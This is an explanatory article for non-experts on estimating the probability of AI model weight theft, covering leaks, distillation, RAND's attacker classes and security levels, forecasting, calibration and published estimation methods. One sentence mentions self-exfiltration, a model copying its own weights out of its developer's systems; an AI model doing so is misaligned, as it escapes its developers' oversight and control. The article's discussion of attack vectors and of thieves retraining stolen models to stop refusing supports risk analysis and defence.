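# Explaining the probability of AI model weight theft, and of similar security failures, to non-experts

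## What is model weight theft, and what does it mean to give it a probability?

Model weight theft occurs when someone copies a closed AI model's weights without the developer's authorisation to have them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Analysts, forecasters and AI companies sometimes express the probability of such a theft as a figure, such as 10 per cent within a year, or as a word, such as "low".

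Most people who see these estimates have no training in security or statistics. They can picture the wrong event, such as a rival imitating a chatbot when the forecaster meant a break-in. They can also mistake the number for a measured rate, like the share of flights that arrive late, when it is somebody's judgement.

### The weights and the value of a copy

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers improve. The developer of a closed model runs the model on its own or rented servers and sends users the answers but not the weights. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so nobody needs to steal them.

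The fullest public study of how to protect weights comes from the American research organisation RAND (2024). It argues that weights are valuable because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, $1,000 buys about 150 million words of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The figures are old for this field, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

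*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to AI emergencies, claims only that "in some (though not all) cases" a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The thief still needs the model's architecture and enough specialised chips to run it. RAND regards the architecture as the smaller obstacle, because an engineer can memorise it and an attacker might infer it from the weights. The weights of a leading model, by contrast, fill terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or block.

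Someone who holds a copy also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, refuse dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who keep making them. It can do none of this when a copy runs on someone else's machines, and the new holder can retrain the model to stop refusing.

The developer also cannot take the copy back. Stolen weights can't be cancelled the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The stolen file works as well as the original, and even if one copy is deleted, others may exist. The developer can train a better model so that the stolen one falls behind, but this protects its business more than it protects people from misuse of the old model.

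### Theft, leak and distillation

An outsider can steal the weights by breaking into the systems of the developer or of a company that stores them for the developer. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, can also steal them, and may be allowed to work with the model but not to take a copy.

In a leak, someone who received the weights legitimately passes them on. Meta, the owner of Facebook, gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably a second, that had leaked and could not be recalled. It cites press reports on LLaMA and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

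Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the answers of another, the "teacher", without copying any weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes this as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills from a large model to a smaller one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. It becomes adversarial when a competitor does it to someone else's model without permission. The student has its own weights, different from the teacher's, and behaves like the teacher only as far as the collected answers allow.

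This is the event that news reports most often present as theft. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the US National Security Agency and CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of drawing billions of tokens out of American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and sent their requests through intermediaries that hid where they came from. That breaks the American companies' terms of use, but the requests go through the same public interface that paying customers use.

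Reports about distillation can use words that suggest stolen files. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) is about distillation, but someone who reads only the headline will probably imagine a break-in. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the advisory's headings for the companies' methods include "exfiltration", a word security staff use for files leaving a building or a network. OpenAI made the distinction more carefully when it accused Moonshot AI of using crafted prompts to expose the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI counted up to 16,000 requests of one kind from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026, and it stated that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or breached a database.

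Distillation may still do a developer serious commercial harm, since the agencies believe that it shortens imitators' development times and cuts their costs. But the defences against it have little in common with those against theft. The agencies advise providers to counter distillation by looking for accounts that run day and night and by altering the answers that suspicious accounts receive, whereas a developer guards against theft by restricting who and what can read the weights file. The probabilities also differ. If the agencies are right, large-scale distillation has already been going on for about two years, so someone who thinks that "weight theft" includes distillation will find an estimate of 5 per cent far too low.

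A model might also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

Even specialists draw these boundaries in different places. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, a wider scope than theft alone.

### Attackers and levels of protection

The probability of theft depends heavily on who attempts it. RAND, in consultation with experts, sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. It then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one more class of attacker than the level below.

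| Attackers | Rough scale of the operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state-level hacking organisations, in routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
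| The most capable states, in operations of the highest priority | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum, so a real attacker may fall between two of them. Insiders belong in the same class as syndicates because, whatever their budget, their jobs give them access that outsiders must work for. The security levels are weaker guarantees than their numbers suggest. RAND says a system at SL3 will "likely" thwart syndicates and insiders, which is a probability expressed in words, and that a system at SL5 could plausibly claim only to stop most operations by the top class. RAND also collected expert judgements on which attacks each class could carry out, and some later estimates draw on them.

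### The public record

In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's one or two leaks, because the two counts concern different events. There may also have been thefts that nobody has detected or disclosed.

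The closest thing to a counterexample since then is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators blamed the first breach, discovered on 6 October, on a well-known criminal group seeking money. The group took billing information and the digital keys that let people and programs into accounts. The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider. A day later, the intruders used that breach to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they gained access to "datasets and other AI-related data". Fireworks notified customers of the second breach on 9 November, according to *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026).

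It is less clear whether the intruders obtained weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says the first group reached partially created AI models in some cases. The business magazine Inc. Russia lists model weights among the data that Fireworks described as compromised in its November statement. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither establishes whose weights these were. This matters because Fireworks mainly offers open models, which anyone may download, so copying one is not weight theft. An intruder who copied a customer's private version of such a model would have stolen closed weights, though not those of a leading developer's best model.

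Prominent models have leaked, and there is an unconfirmed report that a hosting company lost weights, but there is no confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed model. If a forecaster asks only whether "AI model weights" will be stolen, people may disagree about whether that has already happened.

### What kind of number the probability is

Probability can mean long-run frequency, which is how often something happens over many similar occasions. A commuter whose bus came late on 40 of the last 200 mornings can put the chance of a late bus at 20 per cent. Anyone with the same records would get the same figure.

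Suppose she also gives a 20 per cent chance to her sister's moving abroad this year. She has no set of cases to count, because this year will come only once. The number is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly one person expects the event given what she knows. At 20 per cent, she should think it fair to bet £1 for a profit of £4 if her sister goes. Another relative with different information may say 50 per cent without having made an arithmetic mistake.

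A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another. If a phone has a 10 per cent chance of falling onto a hard floor this year, and a 50 per cent chance of cracking given that it falls, the chance that it cracks in a fall is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent. The same multiplication applies to theft in the simplest case, with at most one attempt:

P(theft) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

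Omitting the words "given an attempt" turns a statement about the strength of a company's defences into a much more alarming one about the chance of theft in the coming year.

To judge a single case, people usually start from comparable ones. If 12 of a builder's last 30 kitchens ran late, the base rate for delays is 40 per cent, and a sensible customer starts there before considering what is different about her own kitchen. But someone has to decide which cases are comparable. A life insurer assessing a 40-year-old who smokes and runs marathons could compare him with other smokers or with other runners. Each group is a reference class, and the two have different base rates.

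The remaining idea, calibration, concerns a forecaster's record. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70 per cent if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, but we can learn almost nothing about her calibration from a single dry day.

An estimate of the probability of weight theft is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, though frequencies can inform it. No theft of a leading closed model has been confirmed, so the base rate in the narrowest reference class is zero. But that class covers only a few companies over a few years, and hardly anyone would conclude from it that theft is impossible. A forecaster can widen the class to include leaks, thefts of valuable source code, or break-ins at companies that host models. Each choice gives a different starting point, and the forecaster must then judge how closely AI developers resemble the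 cases in the chosen class.

Some estimates are still better than others. Somebody who puts the probability of theft by a foreign state this year at 10 per cent cannot consistently put the probability of theft by anyone this year at 5 per cent. A forecaster can also show good calibration on many other questions, though that is indirect evidence about this one.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", so the probability of a theft is only part of its risk. A company that calls the risk "low" might mean that a theft is unlikely, or that one would do little damage.

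### Who the non-experts are

The non-experts who receive these estimates face different decisions. Members of the public have to judge how much to trust a company's assurances and whether to support stricter rules. They may also need to know that a theft of weights is not a theft of their own records. At Fireworks, the harm ordinary people could feel came from personal data, and Inc. Russia reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers. Journalists have to decide whether an estimate is news and whether "stolen" is the right word for what happened.

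Directors of an AI company decide how much to spend on security, and whether to hold back a model until its protection improves. Directors of a firm that only uses AI may have to decide whether to leave its private models with an outside host. Legislators decide whether to require a given level of protection, and from which companies. RAND wrote its study partly for policymakers, who cannot question a company about its security unless both sides have some shared idea of which attackers the company's measures would stop.

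## What does a single probability say, and what does it leave out?

Suppose an adviser tells a company's directors that "there is a 5 per cent chance that the weights will be stolen". The number has a definite meaning even though nobody has measured it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) explains such numbers with a basket of lottery coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. The adviser is as confident that the weights will be stolen as she would be of drawing a coupon numbered 50 or lower while blindfolded.

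The adviser and the directors now share a scale, but they may have quite different events in mind.

### Details missing from the sentence

A large developer has many sets of weights, including models it has retired, models it sells, models it has not released and versions saved partway through training. The chance that someone takes at least one of these is higher than the chance that someone takes the best one. A forecaster also has to decide in advance whether unfinished models count and whether "stolen" covers distillation. Fireworks AI confirmed that its first breach affected "incomplete models", Claims Journal reports, and senior American officials have called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

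The probability of theft depends just as much on the attacker. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security reviews put both companies at or below RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the claim. If the report is right, an adviser could honestly give a probability of, say, 5 per cent for theft by criminals and a much higher one for theft by states.

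The directors also need to know what period the probability covers. Engineers usually state a probability per unit of time, such as a year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. A 5 per cent chance this year is far more serious than a 5 per cent chance by 2040. The directors also need to know whether the adviser is assuming that somebody tries. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) model AI-assisted cyberattacks by separately estimating how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. The adviser's 5 per cent could be the chance that an attempt succeeds, or it could combine that chance with the number of attackers and how often they try.

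The sentence also gives no hint of whether a theft that nobody notices would count.

A single probability also leaves out whose belief it is. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have called it perfectly safe to reach inside, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. A developer's security team may likewise know of a break-in last month that an outside forecaster has never heard of. Kaplan and Garrick add, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational people with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probability. That describes ideal reasoners, but two real analysts can read the same audit and disagree, because there is no agreed rule for turning an audit, or a short history without thefts, into a number.

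Finally, the same 5 per cent can rest on very different evidence. One reviewer might study the defences closely and conclude that the yearly chance of theft is close to 5 per cent. A second might be 90 per cent sure that the defences are sound, which would put the yearly chance at 1 per cent, but see a 10 per cent chance of a serious hidden flaw, which would raise it to 41 per cent. Her overall estimate is also 5 per cent (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 41). The directors should respond differently to her estimate, because an inspection for the flaw would move it a long way, either down towards 1 per cent or up towards 41 per cent.

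A more complete statement might be: "On 1 January 2027 our three reviewers, who had read the latest security audit, gave a 5 per cent chance that someone outside the company would copy the complete weights of our best model during 2027. They included undiscovered thefts and allowed for the possibility that nobody would try to steal the weights." This statement still leaves out how bad the theft would be.

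### From one year to five, and from one developer to four

Take an invented figure of 5 per cent a year for one developer. To find the chance of at least one theft over five years, it is easiest to work out the chance that the developer escapes every time. It has a 95 per cent chance of getting through one year, so its chance of getting through five is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or about 77 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent is the chance of at least one theft:

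1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

Adding up a 5 per cent yearly chance of theft over five years gives 25 per cent, which is close to the correct figure. Adding becomes inaccurate over longer periods, because after 20 years it would make theft certain.

The same method works across companies. If four developers each face a 5 per cent chance of losing their weights this year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 per cent. Over five years, the four developers face that 5 per cent chance 20 times in total, and the figure rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Two people who agree about every developer's security can therefore give different figures, 5 per cent for one developer in one year and 64 per cent for at least one of four developers over five years.

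The formula also applies to repeated attempts. If three attackers each try twice a year, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent.

All of these sums assume independence, meaning that one theft, or one escape, does not change the chance of the next. Thefts from AI developers, unlike coin tosses, are probably not independent, partly because companies share suppliers. Inc. Russia names Uber, Notion and Cursor among the companies affected by the Fireworks breaches. At Cursor, which makes coding software, the hacker used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious software extension, so one break-in helped to cause another. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* describes how intruders at Mixpanel, an analytics company that supplied OpenAI, obtained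 names and email addresses of developers who used OpenAI's services. That breach did not put weights at risk, but a breach at a company that stored weights for several developers could expose all of them at once.

Suppose the four developers use one such company. Each year there is a 3 per cent chance that intruders break into it and take everybody's weights, and each developer has a separate 2 per cent chance of losing its weights some other way. Each developer's total risk is still about 5 per cent. But the chance that at least one of them suffers a theft this year is now about 11 per cent, because many of the thefts would happen at the same time. In the extreme case, where a theft from one always means a theft from all, a year with at least one theft is no more likely with four developers than with one.

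| Chance of at least one theft (invented figures) | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 5% | 23% |
| Four developers, thefts independent | 19% | 64% |
| Four developers, one shared supplier | 11% | 43% |
| Four developers, thefts always together | 5% | 23% |

The lower figures are less comforting than they look, because the shared supplier makes it much more likely that all four developers will lose their weights in the same year. The chance is 1 in 160,000 if thefts are independent, but at least 3 per cent with the shared supplier.

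A shared attacker has much the same effect. An intelligence service that decides to target American AI companies will probably try several, and a method that works on one may work on another. In a year when that service is busy elsewhere, all of the companies are safer.

Dependence can also raise the one-year figure, if a thief who gets what he wants from one developer leaves the others alone. But it can raise it only slightly. With four developers at 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one theft can't exceed 20 per cent, and assuming independence already gives 19 per cent. So for anyone unsure about independence, the main concern is that the combined figure is too high.

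The five-year figure for a single developer needs the same caution. The reviewer who suspected a hidden flaw also gave 5 per cent for one year, but if the defences stay as they are, the flaw is present in either all five years or none, so her five-year figure is about 14 per cent instead of 23. The yearly chance will also change as developers improve their security and attackers improve their methods.

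### Theft, discovery and disclosure

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone steals a developer's weights this year. She also thinks the developer has a 50 per cent chance of discovering such a theft, and a 50 per cent chance of making it public if it does. These figures are invented too. The chance of a publicly announced theft is then:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

A forecaster can give 20 per cent to a colleague who asks whether a model's weights will be stolen and 5 per cent to a journalist who asks whether the company will announce a theft. Two people who give those answers can both be right, because they are answering different questions. Kaplan (1997) joked in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that half the world's problems come from people using the same words with different meanings, and an argument between these two forecasters would be an example.

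Forecasting websites often ask whether a company will announce a theft, because they need a result that everyone can check. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...*, which runs until the end of 2026, resolves to "yes" only if Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and believes that the attacker took the weights of a proprietary model. A theft that the company keeps secret would not count. On a strict reading, a theft by an employee who walked out with a copy would not count either, since that is not really a cyberattack. One trader on the site called the question a "triple hurdle", because an attack has to succeed, it has to reach the weights and the company has to announce it.

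Delayed disclosure matters as well as secrecy. Fireworks began notifying customers of its first breach on 7 October. The Chinese-language report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) says the company first stated that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, it confirmed that incomplete models were among the things affected. A forecasting question that covered announcements up to the end of October would have resolved to "no", although the intruders had already been in. Greig reports that one customer, the workplace software maker Notion, heard of an incident on 2 November but learned only on 6 November that the intruders might have reached customer data.

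The chain also shows why a year with no announced theft is only weak evidence that none took place. On the invented figures, there was a 15 per cent chance of a theft that stayed hidden and an 80 per cent chance of no theft. If the year ends with no announcement, the forecaster should lower her estimate of the chance that a theft took place only from 20 per cent to about 16 per cent (15 out of 95).

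Real thefts would not all follow this chain. A thief can reveal the theft by posting or selling the weights, even if the developer would have kept it secret. The 50 per cent for discovery is also an average over very different intruders. If developers caught 80 per cent of thefts by criminals and 20 per cent of thefts by states, and the two were equally common, criminals would account for four out of five discovered thefts, and states would look much less active in the public record than they were.

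### Equal probabilities, unequal consequences

Suppose two developers each face a 5 per cent chance that their model will be stolen this year. One has a model no better than those anyone can download, and might reasonably do nothing more about the risk. The other has an unreleased model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and might delay its next training run until its security improves.

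Kaplan and Garrick deal with this by defining risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario s, its probability p and its damage x form a triplet ⟨s, p, x⟩, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. An invented set for a single developer might look like this.

| What can happen | Chance in a year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals copy a retired model and demand a ransom | 3% | Legal costs and embarrassment |
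| An employee takes the current model to a competitor | 1.5% | The developer loses much of its lead |
| A foreign state copies an unreleased model | 0.5% | The state removes the safeguards and uses the model for cyberattacks |

If no two of these happen in the same year, their probabilities add up to 5 per cent. A director who hears only the total could badly misjudge what the company's spending achieves. Better protection for retired models might cut the first row from 3 per cent to 0.5, which would halve the total without making the most serious theft any less likely.

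Many people instead define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, and TU Delft's textbook gives this definition first. It lets a company compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it prevents on average. Kaplan and Garrick call the definition misleading. A 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million and a 0.05 per cent chance of losing $2 billion both come to an average loss of $1 million, but a company might easily absorb the first loss and go bankrupt from the second. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can reduce a risk to one number, but only by discarding a great deal of information. The multiplication also requires a single unit of damage, and there isn't an obvious one for weight theft. The developer's lost sales are in dollars, while much of the harm from misuse would fall on people with no connection to the company.

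Any such table is incomplete, because nobody can list every way of stealing weights. Kaplan and Garrick therefore add a row for everything the analyst has not thought of, and give that row a probability too. The analyst always has some evidence for that probability, because none of these unknown events has happened so far. This evidence was useful for nuclear reactors, since many plants had run for years. It is much weaker for leading AI developers, which are few and young, so the extra row should have more than a token probability.

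The table does not settle whether the developer should accept the risk, because that depends on the alternatives. Kaplan and Garrick argue that nobody should accept even a small risk if there is an easy way to reduce it. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom Gupta quotes, says stronger protection for weights would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting employees' access, which could slow the company's work. The right decision about a 5 per cent risk therefore depends on whether the company could halve it in a week or only by losing six months.

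### What the outcome shows about the forecast

If it turns out that nobody stole the weights during the year, that does not prove the adviser who said 5 per cent right. She gave that outcome a 95 per cent chance, but a rival who said 1 per cent gave it 99 per cent, and one who said 20 per cent gave it 80 per cent. A theft would be more informative. The adviser thought a theft five times as likely as the rival who said 1 per cent did, so it should raise our opinion of her compared with him. He may still have been right and unlucky, because a single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0 or 100 per cent.

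Many forecasts together can show much more about a forecaster's accuracy than one can. If a forecaster gives each of 200 separate events a 5 per cent chance, about ten should happen. Anywhere from four to sixteen would be ordinary luck, but 40 would show that her figures were far too low. Small samples can mislead, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes only 20 such forecasts has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of the events happen.

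*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau with how often it rained. It rained 7 per cent of the time when the forecast probability was below 20 per cent. It rained only half the time when the forecast probability was 80 per cent or more, so the forecaster was much too sure of rain.

Brier also proposed what is now called the Brier score. In the version most people now use for yes-or-no events, each forecast's score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. A 5 per cent forecast of theft scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 if there is no theft and (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if there is one. Brier's original version counted "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles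 every score. On that doubled scale, his ten example forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who gave 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42.

A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. Suppose three forecasters each assess the same 100 cases, one for each developer in each year, and a theft occurs in five of them. The forecaster who always said 5 per cent averages 0.0475, the lowest and therefore best score of the three. The one who always said 20 per cent averages 0.07, and the one who always said 0 averages 0.05. The forecaster who dismissed theft altogether did almost as well as the one who said 5 per cent, because theft was rare. For rare events, a good Brier score is therefore a poor reason on its own to trust a forecaster.

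Another problem is that people can score forecasts of weight theft only against the thefts they know about. Suppose 20 thefts really happened in those 100 cases, but only five became public. The forecaster who said 20 per cent got the rate exactly right, but anyone who scores her against the public record will give her 0.07, a worse score than that of the forecaster who said theft would never happen.

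## How are estimates of weight theft made, and which have been published?

No theft of a leading closed model has been confirmed, so any estimate of its probability has to rely on judgement. Researchers and forecasters have taken four approaches: asking security specialists to rate methods of attack, splitting an attack into steps and estimating each one, writing dated scenarios of how AI might develop, and pooling many people's forecasts on a website. Some of this work doesn't produce a probability of theft, and the probabilities that do exist mostly concern different events.

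### Rating the methods of attack

RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting at a model's weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for each of its five classes of attacker. The list covers ordinary hacking, stolen passwords, bribery, break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and distillation. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used it, if several experts vouched that it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

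RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It asked them to score the feasibility of attack methods for different classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then showed them a provisional table, collected their corrections, and held workshops where they could debate each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of scores. RAND therefore calls each final score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. It also overruled experts who called a method infeasible for a class of attacker that had already used it several times.

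Each RAND score stands roughly for the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in a class could make one method work, so a score of 4 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of theft. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection, equivalent to SL1. It also counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained.

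Those choices make the scores look more alarming than the chance that one operation ends in theft. If a theft needed three such steps, and each had a 70 per cent chance of working, the operation would succeed about 34 per cent of the time. But attackers can try again, and five independent operations with those odds would produce at least one theft 88 per cent of the time. To turn a table of scores into a probability of theft, we would need to know how many steps a theft takes and how many operations to expect.

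The experts agreed fairly closely about ordinary hacking and the less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers and the recruitment of insiders, and about what states can do. For methods specific to AI systems, most agreed that nobody really knows. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, whose thefts might do the most harm. These scores may also be too low, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

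RAND made the scores for a narrower purpose, to decide what each security level should include. If a method scores above 1 for a class of attacker, the corresponding security level needs a defence against that method. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for amateurs, professionals and criminal syndicates but higher for at least one of the two classes of state attacker, so defences against them belong only in the top levels. A later RAND report applies the same approach to research secrets, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. It describes the protection an organisation would probably need against a given attacker, but doesn't estimate how likely that attacker is to target the organisation.

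A director who sees one of these scores should ask which class of attacker it refers to, how much the experts disagreed, and how her company's protection differs from the basic protection RAND assumed. She should also check the date, because the scores describe what was feasible in 2024 and RAND warned that some of them could change substantially.

### Splitting an attack into steps

Murray and colleagues build an estimate from smaller ones. Their two December 2025 papers cover the harm that criminals and states could do with AI's help, such as holding a small firm's data to ransom. Neither paper estimates the chance of weight theft, but an analyst could model a theft the same way.

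The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
4. Pick tests of AI ability to serve as indicators.
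5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could pass the test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Have a computer draw a value for each quantity from the range an expert thought plausible, work out the year's losses, and repeat this many times.

The result is a spread of possible yearly losses in dollars.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine scenarios. They took the stages of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They then connected the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others. They assume that an attack works only if every stage does, so the chance of success is a product of conditional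 probabilities:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stages 1 and 2) × …

Small errors in the estimate for each stage compound when the estimates are multiplied. An attack with five stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, succeeds 33 per cent of the time. The result would be 17 per cent if the true chance at every stage were 70 per cent, and 59 per cent if it were 90 per cent.

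The estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, came from a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them together and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. A single scenario required about 50 such answers from each expert, which takes weeks or months.

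For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the panel with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered the questions in the roles of five imaginary specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible figures. The researchers also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human panel. Their probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the panel's on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were sometimes as much as 70 per cent lower than the panel's.

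Because of those gaps, the human panel expected AI to raise total yearly losses by far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups could therefore agree closely on probabilities and still disagree about risk, and the loss estimates for the eight scenarios without a human panel may be too low.

The human panel's results were also very spread out. Their average was above the range that contained the middle half of the results, which happens when a few very large values pull it up. If four people predict that losses will double and a fifth predicts that they will rise fiftyfold, the average is nearly twelvefold, which none of them predicted. A legislator who is given only the average from a model like this should also ask for the middle value and the range.

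The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert who allows for being wrong should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's. Murray and colleagues measured this with a correlation, which would be 1 if an expert's ranges always widened with distance from the group. It ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting value and gave a figure a third as high as the one for a world without AI.

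In the scenario closest to weight theft, espionage by a top-level state, the model implied that AI as capable as the best systems of 2025 would reduce the harm, which is hard to believe. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts thought AI tools would slightly hinder very skilled attackers, and small reductions in several quantities multiplied into a large one. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than those in the starting estimates, which lowered the average further. No human panel estimated this scenario, so it is little help in judging how AI affects weight theft.

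Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out any improvement in defences and assume that attackers have full use of the AI. It is also hard to model an opponent who adapts. To check their method, they secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they gave to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch figures that are badly wrong, but the test involved only one person and is weaker evidence that reviewers would catch figures that are wrong but plausible.

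The main advantage of this approach is that it shows where people disagree. Two experts who reach different totals can compare their figures for each stage and find the one that accounts for the difference. A non-expert can get some of this benefit by asking which input would change the answer most and whether a person or a machine supplied it.

### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Dean (2025) explains its security assumptions in *Security Forecast*. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's most advanced model early in 2027. The company then raises its protection to level 4 with help from the American government, which finds out about the theft within a month.

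That forecast gives a date but no probability. A forecaster can choose the course of events he thinks most likely and still think it probably won't happen, because each added detail could be wrong. Dean also follows the branch of the scenario in which the United States and China race each other, so the theft depends on that race.

He did have some evidence for thinking a theft likely. He polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops, and reports "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. He takes this as a sign that companies are far from able to keep states out. People who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than other security professionals do, so the poll is weaker evidence than the same result from a random sample.

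Dean bases some of his numbers on history. He assumes that about 0.5 per cent of the American employees with access to a company's most valuable research secrets are spies or are acting under coercion. He says this is roughly the rate among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If that rate applies to 200 employees, and each is compromised independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is 63 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance is 18 per cent. Readers who know nothing about computers can still question whether an AI company is similar enough to a wartime weapons project for the comparison to work.

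The predicted date of the theft had not arrived by late 2026, but some of Dean's earlier predictions could be checked. He expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to stay at level 2 until 2026 and then work towards level 3, which fits the unverified Financial Times report about the two companies' security. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around the middle of 2026. The American agencies' joint advisory in September still named six separate Chinese companies, which counts somewhat against him, though companies can cooperate closely and keep their own names. These results are only weak evidence about whether the theft will happen.

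### Turning a security level into a probability

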